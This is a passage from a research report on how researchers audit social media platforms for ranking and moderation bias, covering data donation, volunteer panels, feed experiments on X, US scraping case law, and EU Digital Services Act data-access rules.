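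A proposed change to the GDPR could weaken the method. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for a request that isn't exclusively about data protection. This would include requests made for a study. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to require abusive intent, which would probably protect donors.

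### What the files leave out

Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, compared the lists of watched content in three platforms' files.

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | About six months | At most two weeks | Life of the account |
| Links to the content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names the account that posted it | No | Yes | Yes |
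| Identifies ads | No | Yes | Yes |

An Instagram file can therefore show how often a volunteer saw posts from a party's account, but not which posts they were. A TikTok file identifies each video by a link, but researchers must look up the link to find out who made the video and what it was about, and by then some videos will have disappeared. The periods that the files cover also change. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, a German study that collected files in 2024 and 2025, reports that they were typically three months for TikTok and only seven days for Instagram. An Instagram file requested on election day would have left out nearly all of the campaign.

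Karnam and colleagues checked the files' accuracy by running automated accounts for a month, logging everything the accounts did and comparing the logs with the files. TikTok's files matched the logs, but Instagram's and YouTube's had gaps. Real users' files may be less consistent. In a TikTok project that Bruns describes, repeated requests produced different data, and the files covered anything from two days to nine years.

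*Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) pools the experience of 12 data donation projects and lists 14 recurring problems. None of the 12 teams could tell whether the files were complete. One team found Google records that apparently showed people travelling 200 kilometres on foot in half an hour. Platforms also change the files without notice. When Facebook did this during the second round of the German study, the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of donations.

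For research on ranking, the files' worst omission is the recommendations that users ignored. Suppose YouTube recommends 20 videos to a woman, ten of them political, and she clicks on two cooking videos. Her file lists only those two. A man who was offered no political videos but clicked on the same two cooking videos would have an identical list, so a researcher comparing the files would conclude that YouTube had treated them alike.

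TikTok's file comes closer to exposure data because the app plays recommended videos one after another instead of offering a page of choices. But Hase and colleagues complain that platforms don't explain how long something must be on the screen before it counts as "seen". The files also don't show whether a user reached a post through a recommendation or some other way, such as a friend's message. Earlier Facebook and Twitter files had no exposure data, though newer ones have some.

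### Recording feeds as they appear

Software that captures the screen also captures the posts that users ignore. On 5 January 2021 the US news organisation The Markup launched Citizen Browser, a desktop program that logged in to volunteers' Facebook accounts and periodically saved what it found. *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes a panel of more than 1,000 paid participants who supplied their gender, race, age, location, education and politics. By 2 March 2021, 2,601 people had contributed data, according to an extract on The Living Library.

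In January 2021 The Markup reported that very few news stories about the attack on the US Capitol reached both Trump voters and Biden voters on its panel. Before Germany's election that September, the German panel saw posts promoting the far-right AfD more than three times as often as posts from other political groups. Waller, who worked on the project, notes that this was despite the panel including more supporters of the centre-left Social Democrats.

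Neither result shows that Facebook's ranking was responsible. In *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021), The Markup warned readers not to take its comparisons as proof that Facebook chose to target particular groups, because it hadn't accounted for people's friends and social networks. The German result also lacks an inventory, so the reason may be that the AfD's supporters posted more.

Recordings can also show how a person arrived at a post. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022) used a browser extension to track the browsing of 1,181 Americans from July to December 2020. The sample deliberately included many people who had expressed high racial or gender resentment. The extension recorded the whole path to each video, while a donated file would have contained only the views, so the researchers could separate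 views that began with a recommendation from those that began with a subscription or a link on another site.

The National Internet Observatory, based at Northeastern University, now runs a panel of this kind for other researchers to use. According to its page *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have taken part since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active. The data includes participants' Google and Bing searches and the results, ads and AI summaries they saw, which researchers can link to participants' demographics. Testing for bias in search requires this kind of query-by-query exposure data. Academics must apply for access and work in a secure environment on the university's computers.

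Such a panel is hard to keep together. The National Internet Observatory lost an average of roughly 21% of its participants a month, according to its slides. If that rate were constant, about 24% of a group would remain after six months (0.79⁶ ≈ 0.24), so researchers studying how feeds change over a year would need to recruit continually. The panel also leans liberal, has too few older people, Hispanic people and people without a high school education, and includes many professional survey takers, according to the slides.

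A browser extension on a computer also misses everything people see in phone apps. The Observatory collects data from phones as well, and some researchers ask for screenshots. In a Dutch study from 2021, 76% of 404 people agreed to upload a screenshot of their phone's screen-time summary, but only 15% of those who agreed managed it. A donated file, by contrast, covers a person's activity on every device.

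### Who donates, and who refuses

Far more people agree to donate their data than actually do. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked German Facebook users for two small files. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, asked German students and members of an online panel for files from up to four platforms. Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, summarises a conference talk by Ernesto de León, whose team invited members of a random sample of the Dutch population to donate.

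| Study | People asked | Willing | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues | 913 | 79% | 38% |
| Hase and Haim, students | 345 | 63% | 20% |
| Hase and Haim, online panel | 2,039 | 52% | 12% |
| *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, first round | 2,318 | Not given | 13% |
| De León's study, from Bruns's notes | About 4,600 | Not given | 11% |

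The 38% figure makes the method look better than it is, because everyone Keusch and colleagues asked had already let researchers install tracking software on a computer or phone and had just agreed to do an extra paid task. Most of the failures seem to have been technical. Of the 41 people who explained why they hadn't donated after agreeing to, 83% described trouble downloading, opening or uploading the files.

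*How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026) reports that more people drop out when researchers ask for a longer period of Facebook or Instagram data, largely because the platform takes longer to deliver it. Repeated donations are harder still to collect, since 68% of the first-round donors in the four-platform German study didn't donate in the second. Large samples are possible, however. The Nordic Council of Ministers describes a Danish study that set quotas for age, gender and education and collected files from 1,063 YouTube users.

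A low response rate can bias results when donors differ from non-donors, as they often do. In Hase and Haim's online panel, the share of left-leaning people was eight percentage points higher among donors than among all respondents, and the share with strong technical skills was 14 points higher. Donors also used social media more and worried less about privacy. Yet Keusch and colleagues found no difference in how often donors and others used Facebook, and de León's donors were less left-leaning than the sample they came from. Because these differences vary between studies, researchers can't reuse a standard correction from an earlier one.

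### What weighting can repair

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and researchers want to know how many hostile posts it shows them and whether it shows more to one political side. Skilled users mute accounts that annoy them, so they see fewer hostile posts. They are also more likely to donate their data, as are users on the left.

| Type of user | Number of users | Hostile posts per 1,000 shown | Share who donate | Donors |
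|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, skilled | 250 | 10 | 32% | 80 |
| Left-leaning, less skilled | 250 | 30 | 8% | 20 |
| Right-leaning, skilled | 250 | 50 | 16% | 40 |
| Right-leaning, less skilled | 250 | 70 | 4% | 10 |

The true average is 40 hostile posts per 1,000. The 150 donors average (80 × 10 + 20 × 30 + 40 × 50 + 10 × 70) / 150, or about 27, because the people who see the fewest hostile posts are the most likely to donate.

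Weighting means counting some donors more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Half the users lean left, compared with two-thirds of the donors. If the researchers know this, they can count each left-leaning donor as five people and each right-leaning donor as ten. The average rises to 34, which is still too low because skilled people remain overrepresented in both groups.

If the researchers also measured technical skill, they could weight all four groups correctly and get exactly 40. But each of the ten less skilled right-leaning donors would then stand for 25 people, so one unusual feed could noticeably change the result. By a standard rule of thumb, the 150 weighted donors would give an estimate about as precise as one from 85 randomly chosen users.

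Without a measure of skill, weighting by politics, age or gender would fix the error only if one of those closely tracked skill. Weighting also can't help if nobody in a group donates, and it requires reliable figures on all the platform's users. Hase and Haim point out that researchers often can't get such figures. A platform's refusal to share data therefore also makes donated data harder to correct.

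Comparisons between groups can be more reliable than averages. In the example, right-leaning users see 40 more hostile posts per 1,000 than left-leaning users do. The unweighted donors show the same gap (54 against 14), although both of their figures are too low, because skill lowers exposure by the same amount in both groups. If muting helped only left-leaning users, and every right-leaning user saw 60 hostile posts, the donors would show a gap of 46 when the true gap was still 40.

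De León's team tested this on real people. Those who donated data differed from the full sample in personality, politics and digital skills, but these traits were often related to people's use of news, social media and search engines in similar ways in both groups, though a few of the relationships changed direction. This is encouraging for studies that compare how different kinds of users behave, but the team did not test what platforms show them.

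Researchers have had less success preventing the bias. Hase and Haim offered volunteers personal technical help, an analysis of their own media use, or a video about the value of donating. None of these raised the donation rate or made the donors more representative. Students who had to accept help were, if anything, less likely to donate (16% to 19%) than those left alone (24%), perhaps because the appointment was an extra task.

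### Other people in the data

A donated file can contain friends' messages, followers' names and photographs of people who never agreed to take part. Aleksandr Kogan's Facebook quiz drew objections for this reason, and a volunteer's consent doesn't resolve them. Facebook raised a similar objection to NYU's Ad Observatory and AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project, both of which relied on volunteers' browser extensions.

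Donation tools reduce the privacy risk by deleting information before it leaves the volunteer's device. Dona replaces the names in a chat with codes and keeps only details such as the time and length of each message. When The Markup launched Citizen Browser, it explained that the tool automatically removed the names of panelists and their friends. Hase and Haim's software kept the names of accounts on an approved list, such as the German news programme *Tagesschau*, and replaced the names of others, such as a donor's friends, with a placeholder.

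Each protection limits what researchers can learn about bias. If they keep only data from a list of approved accounts, they lose any account they didn't think of in advance, such as an obscure political channel that the algorithm suddenly promoted. Zhao and colleagues note that the length and timing of messages can't distinguish support from hostility, and a study of whether moderators protect some groups better than others needs that distinction. Protection and research conflict most over private chats. But research on ranking mostly needs public posts, so researchers could usually discard the chats and friends' names and keep posts from parties, newspapers and large accounts.

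Letting volunteers review their files does little to protect other people. In the German four-platform study, only 13% of first-round donors deleted anything, and they mostly removed items that obviously revealed something about themselves, such as comments, searches and lists of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted any of their TikTok watch history, which contains only links and times, and this is good for exposure research. But the donors who did delete often removed most of a list (an average of about 80% for affected Facebook lists), and they were about six years younger than the others, which adds another bias.

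### Experiments without the company

Volunteers can also take part in experiments that once required the platform's help. Gauthier and colleagues needed no special access to X because in 2023 any user could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They recruited users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed. At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed.

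In the experiment, people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of views on policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their views.

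Gauthier and colleagues also offered volunteers a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Only 784 people ran it at the start, about 13% of those who had completed the first survey, so its data has the same selection problem as donated files. The saved posts still gave direct evidence of curation. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%. The extension also showed that 89% of those who ran it had kept to their assigned feed.

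Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, went further by writing their own ranking rule. *Science* published the study in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted X's For You feed before the user saw it and sent it to a server, where a language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarising. The server then returned the reordered feed, which took about three seconds the first time a user opened it.

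The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Their feeds were unaltered for the first three days. For the next seven, some people had polarising posts moved far down their feeds, others had extra ones inserted, and control groups saw X's original order. Everyone rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

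Those who saw fewer polarising posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of rising hostility in the United States. But two degrees out of 100 is small, both intervals come close to zero, and nobody knows how long the effect of a single week lasts. Most participants didn't notice a change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

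The extension could reorder the posts X sent but couldn't retrieve others from X, so Piccardi and colleagues had to borrow polarising posts from other participants' feeds to insert them. They cut exposure to such posts by 91% in one group but raised it by only 23% in the other. Their experiment also didn't test whether X's own ranking favours polarising posts. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes, but there was no baseline for judging whether X had amplified them.

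The US 2020 election study, run with Meta, had found no measurable effect on polarisation.

| | Facebook, with Meta | X, Gauthier and colleagues | X, Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
| People | About 23,000 | 4,965 | 1,256 |
| Duration of the change | Three months | About seven weeks | One week |
| What changed | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | Feed switched in either direction | Polarising posts moved down or added |
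| Hostility between parties | No measurable effect | No measurable effect | Fell or rose by about two degrees |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they removed the ranked feed, which is the only change the Facebook experiment made. They suggest that people had begun following conservative accounts while the ranked feed was on, and kept seeing those accounts' posts in their chronological feeds. Facebook had ranked its users' feeds for years before 2020, so turning ranking off for three months may have been too late to undo its influence.

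This explanation is plausible but unproven for Facebook, because the follow data comes only from X. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may also have been easier to influence than those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits and got the same result, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. Piccardi and colleagues changed which political posts people saw, whereas a chronological feed changes nearly everything at once, so opposing effects could cancel out.

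Company partnerships still produce more precise estimates. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect of switching on X's ranking from about 1,200 people, a sample they say was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. With the same design, a sample of 23,000 would have a margin of error less than a quarter as wide and could show whether women and men, or Black and white users, responded differently.

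Working independently also doesn't stop a platform from changing its algorithm mid-study, as Meta did in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues captured feeds only at the start and end, so they could have missed a temporary change. Piccardi and colleagues were better protected, because their extension handled the feed every time a participant opened it and any change by X would have reached the control groups too.

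## Can researchers collect data without the platform's permission?

Gauthier and colleagues captured X's feeds through volunteers' browsers without asking X. Researchers can also scrape public pages or open test accounts, though platforms' terms usually forbid both. Whether these methods are lawful depends on three questions that people often confuse.

| Question | Who can act on it | Position in the United States |
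|---|---|---|
| Is it a crime? | Prosecutors, though companies can also sue under the same law | Unlikely for public pages, less certain for pages behind a password |
| Does it break a contract? | The platform | Possible if the researcher accepted the platform's terms, for instance by opening an account |
| Does it violate privacy or copyright law? | Regulators, and the people whose data or work the researcher copied | Depends on what the researcher copies and publishes |

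### Is it a crime?

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms made a visit unauthorised, an academic who broke them by opening a fake account to test the site would be committing a crime.

Christian Sandvig and other academics challenged the reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that makes it a crime to violate a website's terms. They planned to test whether job sites discriminate by race and gender, which meant giving the sites false information. In March 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. According to MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020), Judge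 John Bates reasoned that terms of service don't give people adequate notice of what is criminal, and that treating violations as crimes would in effect let private companies write criminal law. Bates didn't decide whether the First Amendment protected the research, and his ruling doesn't bind other courts. Website owners can still sue people who break their terms, as DisputeSoft's *Studying Algorithmic Bias Using Fake Online Accounts Does Not Violate the CFAA* points out.

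The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in June 2021, in the case of a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. By six votes to three, the court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them (SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*). Misusing information they were entitled to see is not enough. The court rejected the government's broader reading, which would have made liability depend on restrictions such as terms of service, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers can put information off-limits, or whether contracts and policies can too.

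The third case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, was about scraping itself. hiQ sold employers analyses of their staff based on public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn ordered it to stop. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping pages anyone can open without a password probably isn't access "without authorization". This preliminary ruling decided whether hiQ could keep scraping while the case went on.

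A month later the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what Sandvig's group had planned. The department can withdraw that policy, but for now an American researcher who scrapes public posts is very unlikely to face prosecution.

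### Is it a breach of contract?

hiQ won that round but lost the dispute. In November 2022 a district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the two sides then settled on a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping.

In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in *Meta v. Bright Data* because of how Meta had worded its terms. Bright Data sells scraped data and tools for collecting it. The judge ruled that the terms covered people using Facebook and Instagram, and didn't forbid a company from scraping public pages while logged out. Meta lacked adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and dropped the case soon after the ruling. The ruling didn't settle whether better-drafted terms could ban logged-out scraping.

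X also sued Bright Data, and a judge dismissed its contract claim in May 2024. Bright Data argued that a link to the terms at the bottom of a web page doesn't create an agreement, and Courthouse News reported that the judge seemed to agree. X lost partly on copyright grounds, according to Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). Users own their posts, and the judge would not let X use a contract to gain rights over copying that copyright law doesn't give it.

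These rulings protect some research on bias much better than others. A researcher studying which public posts moderators remove can often collect posts while logged out. But a personalised feed exists only for account holders, and opening an account means accepting the platform's terms. Audits of ranking therefore carry more contractual risk than studies of public posts. Platforms can also limit what logged-out visitors see, as Twitter did in mid-2023 when it temporarily put all posts behind a login.

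### Does it violate privacy or copyright law?

Privacy laws protect the people whose data is collected, so even the platform's permission wouldn't fully settle whether researchers can collect it. The EU's GDPR applies even to public posts if they identify someone. Researchers need a legal basis for collecting these posts, such as a task in the public interest, and must keep no more data than they need. The rules are stricter for data on race, religion, health, sexual orientation and political opinions, which studies of bias often need. These stricter rules have exceptions for research and for information people have clearly made public themselves. The United States has no comparable general federal law.

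Copyright is usually a smaller obstacle. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access to analyse it by computer, and makes contract terms that forbid this unenforceable. In the United States, researchers would normally rely on fair use, which is easier to claim for analysing posts than for republishing them in bulk.

Bypassing a platform's technical protections carries a separate legal risk. In autumn 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by YouTube creators who accuse TikTok's owner, ByteDance, of scraping millions of videos to train AI. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's protections (Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A researcher who downloads a few thousand videos to study recommendations has a very different purpose, but could face the same kind of claim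 if the download tool bypasses similar protections.

### Facebook and the volunteers' extensions

The two best-known disputes over research without permission never reached a court. In 2020 researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that thousands of volunteers installed. It copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. This gave the NYU Ad Observatory targeting information that Facebook's public ad archive left out.

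Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the team, which also cut off their access to the ad archive's API and to CrowdTangle. Facebook said the extension had collected names and profile links of people who had never agreed to take part, and that it had offered the researchers its own data on ad targeting. It also cited its duties under its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that the names belonged to advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and recommended it to users.

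Two days after the suspensions, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter undermined Facebook's legal justification, but it didn't oblige the company to restore the accounts.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, had a similar dispute over Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers installed its extension, which recorded the posts in their feeds. The researchers measured amplification by comparing these posts with everything a set of creators had posted. In 2020 they reported that photos of women in underwear or swimwear were 54% more likely to appear in the feeds than expected from the creators' output, and photos of bare-chested men 28% more likely. Facebook called the research flawed. The sample was small, with fewer than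 40 creators, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Instagram favoured bare skin directly or was predicting what users would like.

In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its project broke Instagram's terms and the GDPR, because it collected data from people who hadn't consented. AlgorithmWatch said its software deleted those people's data as soon as it reached the server. It took Facebook's reference to a "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue. In July it ended the project and deleted the data it had collected. Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit. AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril had reported earlier, in *Left on Read*, that Facebook had threatened other researchers with legal action over its terms.

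Facebook had a stronger privacy objection to AlgorithmWatch's extension, which captured posts from ordinary accounts that volunteers followed, than to NYU's, which collected ads. No outside body examined either project's code and found that it had harmed anyone's privacy.

### X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023. CCDH's report *Toxic Twitter* had estimated that ten accounts reinstated under Musk would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. For that report, CCDH used a free scraping tool to collect 9,615 posts by those accounts through Twitter's search function. For other publications, it had searched Twitter data on Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring service, using a login that belonged to a Brandwatch customer, the European Climate Foundation.

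X argued that CCDH had broken the terms it accepted when it opened an account in 2019 and had obtained the Brandwatch data illegally. It also accused CCDH of choosing data selectively to scare off advertisers, and sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Buying the 9,615 posts at X's current API price would cost about $48.

In March 2024 the federal judge Breyer, in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), rejected every claim and wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". His reasoning turned on X's losses:

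- A company can recover losses from a broken contract only if the other side could have foreseen them when it agreed. In 2019 CCDH couldn't have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and reinstate banned accounts.
- The advertisers left because of what CCDH published. X's lawyers conceded that the company had claimed no damages it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts and never written about them. To recover for damage to its reputation, X would have had to sue for defamation, which is much harder to prove.
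- The claim under the anti-hacking law needed technological harm, such as corrupted files. X had paid for an internal investigation, but the servers belonged to Brandwatch and nothing on them was damaged.

X asked to add claims for the cost of staff time, server load and anti-scraping measures, which its lawyer said could reach $100,000 or more. Breyer refused, partly because he suspected that X wanted to prolong the case. He cited the 2023 survey, in which most researchers feared legal action, as a sign that such lawsuits might deter others.

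The ruling is narrower than CCDH's supporters suggested. In a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, which filed a brief in the case, said the decision had reaffirmed free-speech protections for researchers who scrape. But Breyer didn't decide whether CCDH had broken X's terms, whether a ban on scraping is valid, or whether using a borrowed login counts as unauthorised access. A platform that could prove modest, foreseeable costs from a scraper might have a stronger case than X did.

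X appealed. At a hearing in late September 2026, one Ninth Circuit judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

X's lawsuits can still burden its critics even when X is losing. It also sued Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, over a report that major brands' ads appeared beside neo-Nazi posts. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked a related lawsuit in Ireland, because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

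### What companies can buy

While X was suing CCDH, it was licensing the same kind of data to Brandwatch, which X's complaint called a trusted partner. Brandwatch earns $100 million to $200 million a year from more than 5,000 corporate clients, according to Silverman. He and a colleague posed as customers and interviewed 21 monitoring companies. Some had agreements with platforms, but many scraped data or bought scraped data from other firms. One sales representative said that when Facebook added restrictions, "we found a way to get more data". Platforms buy scraped data too. Meta paid Bright Data to collect data from other websites before suing the company.

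Commercial scrapers face legal risk too. hiQ lost its dispute, and Bright Data has had to fight two of the largest platforms in court. Bright Data could pay for those cases out of its revenue, but a university laboratory has no such income and depends on its platform accounts for future work, so a warning letter may be enough to stop it.

Platforms have a serious security reason to block scraping. LinkedIn blocks about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, according to figures from the hiQ case that Breyer cites, and it can't tell from the traffic which attempts come from academics. Some scraping does great harm. In 2021 a scraped data set with the phone numbers and other details of some 533 million Facebook users appeared online, and Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €265 million for failing to prevent it. A platform that tolerated scraping could therefore be punished for what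 a third party did.

X's lawyers also argued that users expect to be able to edit or delete their posts, and lose that control once someone has copied them. Breyer gave this argument little weight because CCDH had collected only public posts by ten accounts whose posts had been viewed 2.5 billion times. The argument is stronger for users with small audiences, such as a teenager with 40 followers.

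Platforms can at least set conditions for paying customers and cut off those who break them. That control can be weak, as in the Brandwatch affair, where X's contract barred Brandwatch from sharing the data with outsiders but someone got around the ban with a borrowed login.

### Proposals to protect research

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has campaigned since 2018 for a safe harbour, a rule that shields researchers from legal liability if they meet set conditions. It first asked Facebook to write one into its terms, then proposed a law in 2022. The law would stop platforms from suing researchers and journalists for scraping or using test accounts, as long as they were working to inform the public, protected users' privacy and didn't place a real burden on the platform. A version appears in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress.

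The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) addresses the privacy objection by limiting which data researchers should be entitled to collect. Its framework covers four categories:

- posts that reach exceptionally large audiences
- government and political accounts
- other prominent accounts, such as those of celebrities and journalists
- business accounts and ads

The threshold for a widely seen post depends on the country, so a post in Albania can qualify with an audience that would be unremarkable in the United States. Platforms would supply this data through a standing interface and answer special requests, and researchers could also scrape it. Under the framework, scraping is necessary even where an official interface exists, because researchers need it to check what the platform gives them. Facebook's URLs data set supports this, since outsiders found the error in it by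 comparing the data with other figures.

Several people who helped write the framework have been parties to these disputes, including Edelson, Silverman and Alex Abdo, the Knight First Amendment Institute's litigation director. According to the framework, lawsuits against nonprofit researchers had failed on the merits as of 2025, but this overstates what Breyer decided.

The framework's limit to influential posts makes it less useful for research on bias. An algorithm that suppresses posts in a minority dialect keeps them from reaching large audiences, so those posts would never qualify. The framework would work well for studying whether a platform favours one party's politicians, but badly for studying whether it treats ordinary users fairly. Its drafters describe it as a minimum, but a company could easily treat it as the most it has to allow.

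A safe harbour from lawsuits would also not stop a platform from blocking a scraper or closing an account. NYU's team lost its accounts without being sued. An effective law would have to limit suspensions as well as lawsuits, while still letting platforms block scrapers whose purposes they can't verify.

### Pressure from governments

Since 2025 the US government has also pressured people who study platforms. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. The next month the FTC, which had defended the NYU researchers four years earlier, demanded documents from Media Matters about its dealings with other groups that monitor online content. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for Media Matters' reporting.

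In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considers responsible for censoring Americans. In December it applied them to five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The department accused the five of pressuring American platforms to suppress opinions they opposed. Ahmed, a British citizen and permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

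The government objected to campaigning, which CCDH does when it urges advertisers and platforms to act on its findings. An academic who only measures how a feed ranks posts isn't campaigning, but a foreign researcher in the United States can't be sure that officials will draw that distinction. Neither a safe harbour for scraping nor a win in the Ninth Circuit would protect that researcher's visa.

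## What access does the law now require platforms to give?

A safe harbour would stop platforms from suing researchers who collect data themselves, while the EU's DSA requires platforms to supply data. This requirement applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, usually because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of its population. There were about 25 of these in September 2026, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

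### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) of the Act covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their likes. Researchers request this data directly from the platform. The rule has applied since 2023, and platforms mostly comply through their research APIs, though Bekavac and Mayer found that these omit many of the posts users see.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include the inventory, exposure records and ranking scores that tests for bias need. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators decide who gets it, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters makes the final decision. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

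The route to non-public data took much longer to open. The European Digital Media Observatory began a trial of possible procedures in October 2023 (EDMO, 2024). In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act, which sets detailed rules for putting this part of the law into practice. The act took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Data access for vetted researchers*.

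| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible | Non-public, if the research needs it |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's home country |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at research organisations who pass a vetting process |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | The same, and assessing what platforms do to reduce them |

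ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, confirms in *Researchers' access to data* that non-profit groups can use the public route. A campaign group that studies hate speech can therefore ask for posts, but it can ask for records of who saw them only if it works with a university.

Applicants don't have to be in the EU. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that the geographic limit applies only to the purpose of the research. A Brazilian university could request data on how Instagram treats candidates in Germany, but not on how it treats candidates in Brazil.

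The DSA also created a public database of moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's answers for researchers (European Commission, 2025), it tracks platforms' actions in almost real time and has its own research API. Researchers can use it to compare how often platforms remove posts for different reasons. But it leaves out the posts and their authors' identities, so it can't show whether moderators treat groups differently.

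### A sample request

Suppose a team at a German university suspects that Instagram shows posts by women running for a state parliament less often than posts by men with similar followings. The team wants to use Meta's internal records to find out.

The team must first tie the question to a systemic risk. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises the Act's list of these risks as the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors and people's wellbeing. The Instagram study fits easily because it concerns both discrimination and an election. Other biases would be harder to tie to such a risk. For example, a feed that favoured football over handball would be biased under this report's definition, but few regulators would call it a systemic risk.

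Platforms must publish their own annual risk assessments, and the team could quote Meta's to support its case. These documents are long and legalistic, so *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a library that lets an AI assistant search them and cite the relevant pages.

The team must also consider whether public data would be enough, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. It wouldn't be, because the Meta Content Library gives each post's views but not how often Instagram could have shown it. So the team asks for two weekly totals for every candidate's post, the number of times it was in a user's inventory and the number of times it appeared on a screen. Suppose the answer is this:

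| | Times in an inventory | Times shown | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's posts | 4,000,000 | 400,000 | 10% |
| Men's posts | 5,000,000 | 750,000 | 15% |

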